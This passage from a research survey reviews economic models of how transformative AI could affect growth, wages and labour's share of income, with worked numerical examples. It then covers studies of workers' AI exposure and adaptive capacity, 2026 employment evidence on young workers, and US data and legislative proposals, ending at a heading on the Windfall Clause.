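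Saturation is more plausible for defenses that don't depend on knowing the pathogen. Good air filters and masks work against many airborne diseases, including ones nobody has identified. Defenders then need to cover the places where people breathe each other's air, which are numerous but finite, much like the front in the invasion model. Such measures would count as societal adaptation in GovAI's later work.

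## What growth models say about wages and labor's share of income

AI could change who earns what even if nobody builds a dangerous system or uses AI to attack anyone. Most people live mainly on wages, so it matters whether AI raises the value of their work or makes it unnecessary. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the models economists use to study this question. It covers the long run and does not estimate how likely each outcome is.

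Korinek was GovAI's Economics of AI Lead and has since joined Anthropic's economic research team, on leave from the University of Virginia. Philip Trammell worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute when the survey's first version came out in 2020, and now works at the research group Epoch AI and at Stanford. Trammell does not appear to have held a post at GovAI, although GovAI lists the survey among its own research. They revised the survey in September 2025 and published it in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026.

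### How easily machines replace workers

Many of the models use some version of one formula for output, *Y*, which an economy makes with capital, *K*, and labor, *L*:

*Y* = [*aK<sup>r</sup>* + (1 − *a*)*L<sup>r</sup>*]<sup>1/*r*</sup>

Here *a* is the weight on capital, and *r* sets how easily capital can replace labor. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − *r*). If the elasticity is 2, a 1 percent rise in wages relative to the cost of machines leads firms to use about 2 percent more machines per worker. Capital and labor are substitutes when the elasticity is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. Trucks and drivers are complements, because more trucks soon become useless without more drivers.

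If workers earn what an additional worker would add to output, the labor share is

(1 − *a*)*L<sup>r</sup>* / [*aK<sup>r</sup>* + (1 − *a*)*L<sup>r</sup>*]

and the wage is (1 − *a*)(*Y*/*L*)<sup>1−*r*</sup>.

Suppose *a* is 0.4 and both *K* and *L* are 1. Output is then 1, the wage is 0.6 and labor's share is 60 percent, whatever the elasticity. Now let capital grow to 100 while labor stays the same. At an elasticity of 2, *r* is 0.5, so the bracket equals 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 = 4.6. Output is 4.6 squared, or about 21. Labor's share drops to 0.6/4.6, or 13 percent, but the wage rises 4.6-fold. Other elasticities give very different results:

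| Elasticity | Output | Wage, compared with before | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.7 times | 99% |
| 1 | 6.3 | 6.3 times | 60% |
| 2 | 21.2 | 4.6 times | 13% |
| Infinite | 40.6 | Unchanged | 1.5% |

A worker in the economy where labor receives 99 percent of income earns less than one in the economy where labor receives 13 percent, because the second economy is so much larger. The labor share is therefore a poor guide to living standards, although it is a good guide to inequality.

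### Better machines and machines that do everything

If AI is only a better kind of capital, it has the same effect in the formula as a larger *K*. At an elasticity of 0.5, output in the example cannot exceed 1.67, however good the machines become, because there are too few people to work with them. Wages rise toward the same limit, and labor's share approaches 100 percent. Growth must then come from technology that makes workers more productive. In rich countries, that technology has improved by about 2 percent a year since the Industrial Revolution.

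Once AI pushes the elasticity above 1, capital can drive growth by itself, and labor's share falls toward zero. Wages still rise quickly as long as people and machines are not perfectly interchangeable, because abundant machines make human work more valuable even if it differs only slightly from what machines do.

If machines are perfect substitutes for workers, the formula becomes *Y* = *AK* + *BL*, where *B* is what a worker produces and *A* is roughly how many machines a machine can build in a year. Once machines do nearly all the work, capital grows at the rate *sA* − *d*, where *s* is the fraction of output people save and *d* is the fraction of machines that wear out each year. If people save a quarter of output and 5 percent of machines wear out each year, an *A* of 0.4 gives 5 percent growth and an *A* of 0.8 gives 15 percent. Growth would therefore speed up as machines kept improving.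 The wage equals *B*, so it rises only as fast as people become more productive without help from the machines.

Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same mix of skills as the existing population, wages return to their old level once investment catches up. If the immigrants' skills differ, some existing workers lose, but existing workers' total pay rises.

Wages can also fall if investors can choose between buying tools for workers and building robots that need no workers. As robots improve, investors move money from tools to robots, which makes workers less productive. If capital earns a third of the income in the part of the economy that employs people, wages rise only if worker productivity grows more than half as fast as robot efficiency. If worker productivity grows at its historical rate of 2 percent a year, wages would fall if robots improved by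 more than 4 percent a year.

Land and other natural resources could limit all this. Trammell and Korinek assume that resources keep a fixed 5 percent of income, slightly more than they earn today. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, full automation would raise long-run growth from about 1.5 to 20 percent a year, but workers would do worse than in the model without land because people and machines would share the same limited resources. If all progress went into better machines and these were perfect substitutes for people, wages would fall toward zero, but they would still rise if the elasticity of substitution were below 20. These results depend on resources staying fairly easy to replace. If resources became a hard limit, growth would eventually slow and most income would go to the owners of those resources, although people now use less than one five-thousandth of the energy that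 reaches the Earth as sunlight.

Full automation does not require a sudden breakthrough in AI. If a robot that can do any job costs a fixed amount to build, wages that keep rising will eventually make it cheaper than a person. Trammell and Korinek therefore expect fast growth and a falling labor share at some point, and doubt that governments could steer technology away from this forever. Some demand for human workers would probably remain in areas such as childcare, sport and religious services. They point out that real spending on horses has not fallen to zero since cars replaced them. But such spending can hold steady while its share of a growing economy shrinks to almost nothing.

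### Automation one task at a time

AI has so far taken over particular tasks, which a single elasticity for the whole economy describes poorly. Trammell and Korinek also cover a model by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones in which production consists of many tasks that complement one another. Machines can do a fraction *b* of the tasks, and only people can do the rest. Suppose there is one worker, enough machinery to do the work of ten, and an elasticity between tasks of 0.5. As long as people do only the tasks that machines can't, output is 1/[*b*²/10 + (1 − *b*)²], and the worker's position changes as follows:

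| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6 | 1.5 | 99% |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 70% | 7.2 | 4.7 | 65% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 100% | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

Automation raises the worker's wage at first, because machines take over some tasks and the worker can concentrate on the others, which are now the scarce part of production. The wage peaks when machines can do about 70 percent of the tasks, then collapses because too few tasks are left that only a person can do. The first three rows show only the rise, so they are misleading on their own. With more machinery, the peak would come later.

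*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) examines whether an economy ever reaches full automation. It ranks tasks by how much computation a machine needs to perform them, and machines become able to perform higher-ranked tasks over time. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, some work always remains for people. In *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), Korinek calls one version of this "business as usual": the fraction of tasks that machines can't do shrinks at a steady rate but never reaches zero. If complexity has an upper limit, machines reach it in a finite time. Korinek and Suh's main AGI scenario has this happening in 20 years and a more aggressive one in 5, which matches the range given by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. In both of these scenarios, wages first rise and then fall.

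The case for a limit is that the human brain can do only a finite amount of computation. A common reply is that technology keeps creating new tasks, and few people a century ago could have imagined the job of web developer. Trammell and Korinek accept that this makes full automation more distant than a count of today's tasks suggests. But people would do the new tasks with the same finite set of abilities, so machines with all of those abilities could do them too. This seems right about what is possible, but it doesn't establish that using a machine would always be cheaper, a question that Restrepo's argument, below, addresses.

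The level at which wages settle is much less certain than the hump. Trammell and Korinek show that two versions of the model can fit today's data equally well but give different wages after full automation, because nobody can separately observe how much technology adds to labor and how much it adds to capital.

### AI that does research

Machines that only replace workers in production leave the pace of invention alone. Models of research usually start from an equation for the growth rate of technology:

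*g* = *cR<sup>λ</sup>* / *A<sup>β</sup>*

*R* is the amount of research effort, *A* is now the level of technology, and *c* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress, and it is below 1 if they duplicate or wait for one another's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that *λ*/*β* is about 1/3 for the US economy. Growth therefore slows if the number of researchers stays constant.

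Suppose machines take over research but production still needs people. Better technology raises output, and some of that output is invested in more machines to do research. Research effort then grows in proportion to *A*, which changes the exponent on *A* in the equation from −*β* to *λ* − *β*. Growth keeps accelerating only if *λ* is greater than *β*, and by Bloom's estimate it is far smaller. If the population grew by 1 percent a year, automating research would raise the long-run growth of technology only from about 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year. Wages would rise with technology, and labor would probably keep a substantial share of income because production would still need workers.

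If capital also does part of production, the feedback is stronger. Let *α* be the exponent on capital in production, which equals its share of income in this model. A rise in technology now increases output directly and then again through the additional capital, so capital grows in proportion to *A*<sup>1/(1−*α*)</sup>. The condition for growth that keeps accelerating becomes

*λ*/(1 − *α*) > *β*.

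With Bloom's estimate, capital's share would have to exceed two-thirds. But Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue that the average ability of researchers fell as their number grew, which would make research look less productive than it is. AI need not have this problem, because developers can copy their best model. Ekerdt and Wu's estimate of 3/5 lowers the threshold to 40 percent, about what capital earns in the United States today. Whether automating research would cause runaway growth in this model thus depends on a moderate disagreement about past research. Once machines can fully replace people in production too, the condition holds for any *λ* and *β*, and labor's share goes to zero.

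Returns also differ between industries. The ratio is about 5 for semiconductors if chipmakers gained nothing from research elsewhere, and Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's figures imply a ratio above 1 for AI software. An industry that increases its own number of researchers could therefore accelerate even if the rest of the economy did not. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if software were as efficient as the brain, Nvidia's chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers.

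Other models imply a lower ceiling. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, however many researchers are available. AI may also need data that only real economic activity produces, in which case a million virtual scientists would run short of it. And companies may invest less in an invention if they expect a rival to replace it with a better one within weeks. Even so, a temporary burst of research could matter a great deal if it produced the robots that production still lacked.

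### Bottlenecks and the size of the gains before 2030

The economist Charles Jones accepts that AI could eventually transform growth but expects it to take a long time. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he compares production to a chain held back by its weakest links. For example, a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

In the task model with an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited free machines raise output to only 1/(1 − *b*)² times its original level. Automating a tenth of tasks adds 23 percent, automating half multiplies output by four, and automating 90 percent multiplies it by a hundred, so most of the gain comes from automating the last tasks. Huge progress in one field, such as programming, is therefore compatible with slow growth overall.

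Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, gave one of the best-known low estimates. It rests on a theorem by Charles Hulten, under which the gain in productivity is roughly the share of the economy's costs that AI affects, multiplied by how much AI reduces them. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, build on the same method and consider three possible paths to 2030:

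| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI affects, weighted by pay | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Part of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | More than 100% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth that year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
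| Labor share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

Acemoglu's figure is slightly below the modest column. It was reasonable for the AI of its time, but its inputs are out of date. Korinek and colleagues put the share of affected tasks at 14 percent in mid-2026, using cautious figures from late 2025, and assume that people use AI for about a tenth of the work in those tasks. By the same method, AI would have raised productivity by only 0.25 to 0.4 percent so far, which would be hard to see in national statistics. The large effects in the other columns come from AI spreading to more tasks and improving at each one, and almost all of them occur after 2027.

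In the extreme scenario, total labor income is almost the same as without AI. Wages are higher on average, but about 12 percent of workers are unemployed, so nearly all the additional income goes to owners of capital. Wages also depend on how quickly investors can add capital. If machines and data centers stay scarce, their owners can charge more, and the average wage can be lower than without AI.

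Anthropic, which sells AI, published these scenarios. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to them and leave out advances in robotics and some of the feedback from research. Even the extreme scenario raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 percent by 2030, which they describe as probably a lower bound.

### Pay when machines can do everything

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), a chapter in a National Bureau of Economic Research volume on transformative AI, Pascual Restrepo asks what people would earn once AI could do every job. Restrepo, an economist at Yale who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, separates *bottleneck work*, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from *supplementary work*, which can stay fixed as the economy grows. Producing energy is probably bottleneck work. Restrepo suggests that the arts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics are supplementary.

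All bottleneck work is eventually automated in this model. If people still did some of it, growth would soon stall, because the number of people is fixed. Supplementary work may stay human, but only because automating it isn't worth the computing power. Fortune (2026) reported the theory as good news of a sort, since machines might never take over much of today's work. That work could still pay poorly, because a person's wage can't exceed the cost of the computing power that would replace them.

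Restrepo nevertheless finds that wages would be higher on average than before AGI. A worker's wage depends on how much computing power the same work would need, because the worker frees up that computing power for other valuable uses. Labor's share of income still goes to zero, because computing power keeps growing and the number of people does not. This could take a while. If Nvidia's chips can run 10 million human-level minds, people still outnumber those minds by about 800 to one. If the chips' total capacity keeps doubling every ten months, as it has recently, there would be as many minds as people after about eight years.

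Restrepo finds no runaway growth, even when AI does the science, partly because Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given. In Trammell and Korinek's models, by contrast, better technology leads to more machines, which lead to still better technology.

### Whether labor's share would really reach zero

*Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, brought the argument to a wider audience. They start from Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, when each additional machine made workers more valuable and other machines less so. This limited inequality, but full automation would remove that limit. If all income came from capital, it would be at least as unequal as wealth. On the Gini scale, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means that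 one person has everything, US income before redistribution scores 0.42 and US wealth 0.75. Stocks, which would gain more from AI than houses, score above 0.9. Trammell and Patel conclude that only a global tax on capital could prevent extreme inequality.

The economist Brian Albrecht replied in Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that a rising capital share need not reach 100 percent. Savers add capital only while its return covers wear and tear and rewards them for waiting. Once the return falls below that level, they stop adding capital, perhaps when it earns 60 or 70 percent of income. Rapid progress also makes last year's chips obsolete, so investors need a higher return. Albrecht says labor's share could otherwise reach zero only if people and machines were perfect substitutes, which would make labor worthless. "Worthless" is too strong, since the wage in Trammell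 and Korinek's simplest version does not change.

Extending the earlier example lets us test both positions. Suppose the elasticity is 2 and capital is at first worth 3.5 times annual output, the ratio Korinek and colleagues assume. Capital then earns about 11 percent a year before depreciation. The return falls as people add more capital, but never below 4.6 percent. If savers want 4 percent after depreciation and 5 percent of capital wears out each year, they stop adding capital when the return reaches 9 percent, and labor's share settles at 49 percent. If machines become twice as productive, the return never falls below 9.1 percent, so capital grows forever and labor's share falls toward zero. But if obsolescence also raises annual depreciation to 10 percent, capital eventually stops growing, and labor's share settles at 35 percent.

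Albrecht is therefore right that easy substitution isn't enough. But obsolescence depends on how fast machines are improving, while the return depends on how good they already are. If machines keep improving at a steady pace, the return will eventually exceed any fixed cost of obsolescence, unless land, energy or a lack of demand holds it down. Albrecht's middle scenario looks more convincing as a transition than as a permanent state. The transition could last decades, and Albrecht's warning that taxing capital would reduce wages applies during that time.

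### What the economy shows so far

Past data give little evidence that capital already replaces labor easily. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017, which found that capital was not highly substitutable for labor in the United States. A later review by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues also supports an elasticity of substitution no higher than 1. These estimates describe machines that needed people to run them, so they are of little use for predicting the elasticity once AI can run the machines.

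Labor's share has moved slowly too. According to Trammell and Patel, capital's share in developed countries has historically stayed between 20 and 40 percent. In the United States, the labor share fell by just over four percentage points in the four decades after 1980, about as much as it would fall in four years in Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario. William Nordhaus looked in 2021 for signs of an approaching economic takeoff, such as faster growth or a surge in computers' share of capital, and did not find them. Trammell and Korinek report that data up to 2025 do not change this. They add that a takeoff beginning with automated research might give very little warning in economic statistics.

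AI's clearest effect on growth so far comes from building it rather than using it. Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software made up 4 percent of US GDP in the first half of 2025 but 92 percent of its growth (Fortune, 2025). He added that without this investment, interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower, and other industries might have made up about half the difference. *AI capex and the 'wealth effect' from tech stocks (like Nvidia)* (Edwards, 2026) reports a lower estimate from Pantheon Macroeconomics, which credited AI investment with nearly a fifth of annual growth of 2.2 percent.

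Official US growth figures may be too low. According to Epoch AI's *Phil Trammell* page, a report that Trammell co-wrote in August 2026 found that US statistics miss most of the income Nvidia generates in the country and so understate GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points, a gap that could reach 2 points by 2028. Much of the missing income is probably profit, in which case the statistics also overstate labor's share.

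## Which workers are exposed to AI and how well they could adapt

Growth models describe what AI might do to the average wage, but not whether losses would fall on programmers, receptionists or truck drivers. To study that, economists estimate the share of a job's tasks that AI could do or speed up, which is called the job's *AI exposure*. Exposure is not a forecast of job loss, because a lawyer who drafts contracts twice as fast may take on more clients, go home earlier or replace a colleague.

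### How researchers rate a job

Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, rated the exposure of American jobs to large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Three of the four authors, including Sam Manning, then worked at OpenAI. They used O\*NET, a US government database that divides 1,016 occupations into 19,265 tasks, and sorted the tasks into three groups:

- A task is *directly exposed* if a chatbot alone could cut the time it takes by at least half, without a loss of quality that the recipient would notice.
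- A task has *software-assisted exposure* if a chatbot alone could not save that much time but software built on the same model could.
- All other tasks are unexposed.

Eloundou and colleagues call the threshold of one half somewhat arbitrary. They chose it because raters could apply it easily, and set it high because they expected real savings to be smaller than the estimates.

Suppose a job has 20 equally important tasks, of which three are directly exposed and six are exposed only with extra software. Counting only the first group gives an exposure of 15 percent, and counting both gives 45 percent. Eloundou and colleagues' main measure gives the software-assisted tasks half weight, because someone still has to build and install the software, so the job's exposure is 30 percent. These figures are close to the averages they found across occupations. On the main measure, about 80 percent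 of American workers have jobs with at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19 percent have jobs with at least half exposed. Better-paid jobs tend to be more exposed, whereas earlier waves of automation mostly affected routine work.

The ratings for single tasks are not very reliable. Human raters and GPT-4 agreed about direct exposure on 81 percent of tasks, but they would have agreed on about 75 percent by chance, because each marked only about 15 percent of tasks as directly exposed. Their ratings on the main measure match much better when averaged over each occupation. The human raters also knew language models better than they knew the jobs, and some results look odd, such as fairly high exposure for barbers.

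In *Extending "GPTs Are GPTs" to Firms*, Labaschin, Eloundou and colleagues (2025) applied the scores to 7,894 publicly traded US companies, using the number of people each company employs in each occupation. In the average company, 17 percent of tasks are directly exposed. The share rises to 47 percent if software-assisted tasks are counted at half weight and 77 percent if they are counted at full weight. These companies score higher than the average occupation, probably because they employ many office workers. Most of their exposure depends on software that they would still have to connect to their own systems.

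### What happened when law students used AI

A randomized trial can measure some of what the raters had to guess. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026) gave upper-level law students six tasks of the kind junior lawyers do. According to Michigan Law (2025), 127 students took part. For each task, the researchers randomly assigned each student to use o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons through a problem before answering; Vincent AI, a legal tool that looks up sources and bases its answers on them; or no AI.

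Both tools improved the quality of the work, whereas earlier studies of GPT-4 mainly found that it made legal work faster. Productivity rose in five of the six tasks. The 2025 working paper reported the significant gains as 38 to 115 percent with Vincent AI and 34 to 140 percent with o1-preview, while the version published in 2026 gives 50 to 130 percent for the two together. The tools helped most with complex work, such as writing persuasive letters and analyzing complaints. Vincent AI did not increase the number of invented facts and cases.

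The results also show how strict the exposure threshold is. Halving the time a task takes means a productivity gain of 100 percent. If quality stays the same, a 34 percent gain saves only about a quarter of the time, while a 140 percent gain saves 58 percent. Some tasks on which AI clearly helped would therefore count as unexposed. Working lawyers might save less time overall, because they have to call clients and wait for colleagues, which students doing set exercises don't. The trial also can't show whether a law firm with faster junior lawyers would hire fewer of them.

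### Four things that help after losing a job

Exposure scores don't show how much a worker would suffer if the job disappeared. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, therefore built an index of *adaptive capacity*, the means that workers have to get through a job loss. Both authors are at GovAI. The index covers 356 occupations, which employ 95.9 percent of the US workforce, and has four components:

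| Component | What it measures | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Savings | The occupation's median wealth, without homes, businesses and vehicles, minus unsecured debt | Census Bureau survey, 2022–2024 |
| Transferable skills | How closely the job's skills match those of other occupations, especially large and growing ones | O\*NET and official job projections to 2034 |
| Local job density | Workers per square mile in the areas where people in the occupation work | Lightcast, a labor data company, 2023 |
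| Age | The share of workers aged 55 or older, which lowers the score | Census Bureau survey, 2024 |

Each component has some support from research on layoffs. For example, one study found that workers aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to find a new job than those aged 35 to 44. The evidence on savings is more mixed. Savings let people spend longer looking for work and keep up their spending, but most studies find little effect on pay in the next job.

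Manning and Aguirre convert each component into a *Z-score*, which measures how many standard deviations an occupation is from the average. They average the four scores with equal weight and rank the occupations from 0 to 100. A score of 75 means the occupation's average worker has more adaptive capacity than 75 percent of American workers.

Exposure to AI and capacity to adapt tend to rise together, with a correlation of 0.50. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million have above-median adaptive capacity. Another 6.1 million are in the bottom quarter for capacity, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs. Women make up 86 percent of this group, according to Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, written for the Brookings Institution. The group's share of workers is highest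 in college towns and state capitals such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Springfield, Illinois, where universities and government offices employ many clerks.

*An Open-Data Pipeline for Measuring Occupational AI Vulnerability* (2026), a replication that replaces Lightcast's figures with public data, reports a correlation of 0.47 between AI exposure and workers' capacity to adapt. The link depends heavily on savings, though. Manning and Aguirre's published correlations imply that an index of the other three components would correlate with exposure at only about 0.30. Much of the result therefore arises because AI can help with work that pays well enough for people to save.

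### An office clerk and a financial analyst

General office clerks and financial analysts have the same exposure score, 50 percent. There are 2.5 million clerks and 341,000 financial and investment analysts. The clerks' adaptive capacity is 22 and the analysts' is 99. The component scores below are invented to show how the calculation could produce those results:

| | Office clerks | Financial analysts |
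|---|---|---|
| Savings | −0.6 | +1.8 |
| Transferable skills | −0.2 | +1.1 |
| Local job density | −0.2 | +1.3 |
| Age, with the sign reversed | −0.7 | +0.9 |
| Average | −0.43 | +1.28 |
| Published adaptive capacity | 22 | 99 |

The averages are realistic if occupations' scores roughly follow a bell curve with the spread that the published correlations imply. An analyst with such scores could live on savings for months while applying to many employers nearby. A clerk might have to take the first job offered, even if it paid less.

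The clerks may also help explain why two versions of the research give different figures. The working paper of January 2026 gives 6.1 million, which the Brookings account repeats. The abstract of Manning and Aguirre's chapter in a National Bureau of Economic Research book gives 3.3 million. That version covers only 300 occupations and 91.9 percent of the workforce. It is probably left over from an earlier draft, since the bureau also lists it at a web address based on the paper's 2025 title.

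A different sample changes both the scores and the cutoffs between quarters of the workforce. Office clerks, at 22, are just below the cutoff of 25. On the same bell-curve assumption, raising one of their four components by about a fifth of a standard deviation would move them above the cutoff and reduce the count from 6.1 to 3.6 million. This could explain most of the difference, although neither abstract confirms it. Either way, the count reflects which side of the cutoff one very large occupation falls on more than it reflects how many people are in trouble.

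### Where the measures can mislead

The first weakness is that exposure scores only partly predict who uses AI. A review published by Brookings notes that several clerical occupations rank high on exposure but low on actual use. Manning and Aguirre cite a correlation of about 0.67 between exposure and use across occupations, so exposure accounts for a little under half of the variation in use. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed American workers about the tasks they use AI for and also found that exposure scores explain only part of the pattern. Clerks who rarely use AI can still lose work to it, because an employer can automate their filing without giving them a chatbot.

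The scores are also old, based on the language models of early 2023, before AI agents could carry out long projects on a computer. If software-assisted tasks should now count fully, average exposure across occupations is about 46 percent instead of 30, and the ranking of occupations may have changed too.

Two jobs with the same average exposure can also have different prospects, depending on how that exposure is spread across their tasks. Papanikolaou (2025) makes this point in *Discussion of “AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers”*, a comment on the 2025 draft. Automatic switching replaced nearly everything a telephone operator did, and demand for operators collapsed, whereas software that files an economist's expense reports leaves the economist more time for research. Papanikolaou and colleagues found that employment falls when AI affects an occupation's tasks broadly, but that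 workers can shift to other tasks when the effect is concentrated in a few.

In American data from 1980 to 2010, Papanikolaou and other colleagues found that even technologies that increased demand for an occupation slightly reduced the earnings of its existing workers, while new entrants earned more. Older and relatively well-paid workers lost the most, perhaps because their skills were specific to the old way of working. Occupation averages hide such differences between workers. Manning and colleagues give the example of two network architects who get the same high score on the index, a 30-year-old in San Francisco who has worked in several industries and a 56-year-old who has spent a whole career at one small company elsewhere.

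Papanikolaou also questions how the index is built, arguing that it leaves out housing, the main form of saving for many families, and that its four components should be weighted using research on layoffs rather than equally. Manning and Aguirre tested other versions and found that the overall correlation held up, but scores for individual occupations are more sensitive to such changes.

A more serious problem would arise if AI reduced employment in many occupations at once. The formula for transferable skills is

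*T<sub>i</sub>* = Σ *E<sub>j</sub>S<sub>ij</sub>*(1 + *g<sub>j</sub>*) / Σ *E<sub>j</sub>*(1 + *g<sub>j</sub>*)

where *E<sub>j</sub>* is employment in occupation *j*, *S<sub>ij</sub>* is how similar its skills are to those of occupation *i*, and *g<sub>j</sub>* is its projected growth. If every occupation lost half its jobs, the top and bottom of the fraction would both halve, and *T* would stay the same. The final score is also a ranking, so it can't fall for everyone. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that the index works best for isolated job losses, because the research behind it mostly covers local layoffs. When related occupations shrink together, the number of jobs left may matter more than a worker's savings or skills.

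Evidence on retraining supports this concern. Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025), in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, studied 1.6 million periods of government-funded job training between 2012 and 2023. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (2025), workers from AI-exposed jobs gained substantially from training, though 25 percent less than workers from less exposed jobs. Those who trained for AI-intensive occupations gained 29 percent less than exposed workers who chose more general training. The gains came mainly in the most recent years, when employers were short of workers. Training might therefore help least in a slump, when more people would need it.

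Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues are more optimistic in *Labor, Despite AI*. In their model, long-run unemployment stays below 6.5 percent even if AI becomes 90 percent cheaper to adopt and exposure grows ninefold over 20 years. The main reason is that workers retrain. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, by contrast, about 12 percent of workers are unemployed. Both could be right, because the scenario describes a rapid transition and the model describes where the economy eventually settles.

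### What employment data show in 2026

The economist Jon Hartley and his colleagues found that many workers now use generative AI but that "substantial aggregate labor-market disruption is not yet visible" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *More optimistic results on AI and job markets*, 2026).

The evidence on young workers is more worrying. As the Brookings review reports, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in payroll records that employment had fallen more for young workers in highly exposed occupations than in less exposed ones. By August 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The gap among young workers came mostly from employers hiring fewer of them rather than dismissing more.

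Researchers still dispute whether AI caused this. The Brookings review also cites Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag, who found in a government survey that unemployment had risen less in more exposed occupations. Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet found that job postings in exposed occupations began to decline in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. That timing fits rising interest rates better than AI. But the gap in the payroll records remains after researchers account for interest rates and exclude technology companies. The declines are also concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to automate tasks, so it is more likely than not that AI had at least some effect.

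If so, the adaptive capacity index is designed to identify a different group of people. An occupation scores lower if many of its workers are over 55 but not if many are under 25, although Manning and Aguirre tested a version that accounts for young workers. The index also measures how well people would cope after losing a job, so it doesn't cover graduates who were never hired.

Some of the missing jobs may have moved outside companies. Liya Palagashvili, an economist at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, told a Senate subcommittee that solo self-employment had risen disproportionately in exposed occupations since early 2024. Company payroll data would not include this work. Palagashvili described the pattern as a correlation and did not say AI had caused it.

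### Better data for the Department of Labor

Given this uncertainty, Manning (2025) recommends monitoring AI's effects while preparing to help workers in *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI*, a submission to the US government. The government would track hiring and job losses in the most vulnerable occupations and publish quarterly figures on which occupations people move between. It could then check today's predictions against what happened.

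In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the Department of Labor to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* (2025), which GovAI lists among Manning's publications, proposes four tasks for the hub. It would obtain anonymized usage data from AI developers and employment data from payroll and hiring companies, support new questions about AI in federal surveys, and ask a small group of economists to analyze the data and publish regular forecasts. Linking the usage and employment data would help most with the dispute over young workers, because researchers could replace exposure scores with evidence of how people in each job use AI.

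A later post, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026), notes that the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate covers about 60,000 households, too few to study young workers in a single occupation. But nearly all employers already report each worker's earnings to their state's unemployment insurance agency. If states also required them to report occupation and hours, researchers would have records for almost every employee in the country. The post warns that even these records would not prove what AI had caused, since companies often adopt AI while expanding or restructuring for other reasons.

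### What Congress has proposed

GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* covers six bills, introduced between March 2025 and March 2026, that mainly aim to improve data and support training. One of them, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, would require public companies and federal agencies to report layoffs, hiring, unfilled positions and retraining that result from AI, according to the National Law Review's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025). GovAI's brief questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI. One reason for doubt, according to the Brookings review, is that executives would rather credit AI for layoffs than admit they hired too many people after the pandemic.

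Another approach is to pay for better predictions. Nextgov's *AI's impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny* (2025) describes a measure that would provide $7 million over five years for prizes to develop tests of how well AI can automate or assist with particular jobs. It would also fund a forecasting competition on near-term labor market questions. The Senate subcommittee that heard Palagashvili's testimony was considering the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which aims to improve federal data and forecasts. Allwork.Space reported after the hearing that Congress had not passed the bill.

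GovAI's brief also questions whether pilot programs, grants and tax credits for training could expand fast enough if AI's effects came quickly. It suggests strengthening unemployment insurance and creating programs that grow automatically with the damage. Manning had proposed something similar in 2025, an assistance program for workers in high-risk occupations, modeled partly on Trade Adjustment Assistance, which helped Americans who lost jobs to foreign competition. Workers would qualify by occupation, so they wouldn't have to prove that they lost their jobs because of AI. But if the government used the adaptive capacity index to decide who qualified, as Manning and colleagues suggest it could, a small change in the data might add or remove 2.5 million office clerks. Testing each applicant's income or savings would be slower but fairer.

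All of these measures assume that displaced workers can eventually find other work. Under full automation, which Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* also considers, training and job-search help would do little good, and people would need a source of income other than wages.

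## The Windfall Clause and other ways to share the gains

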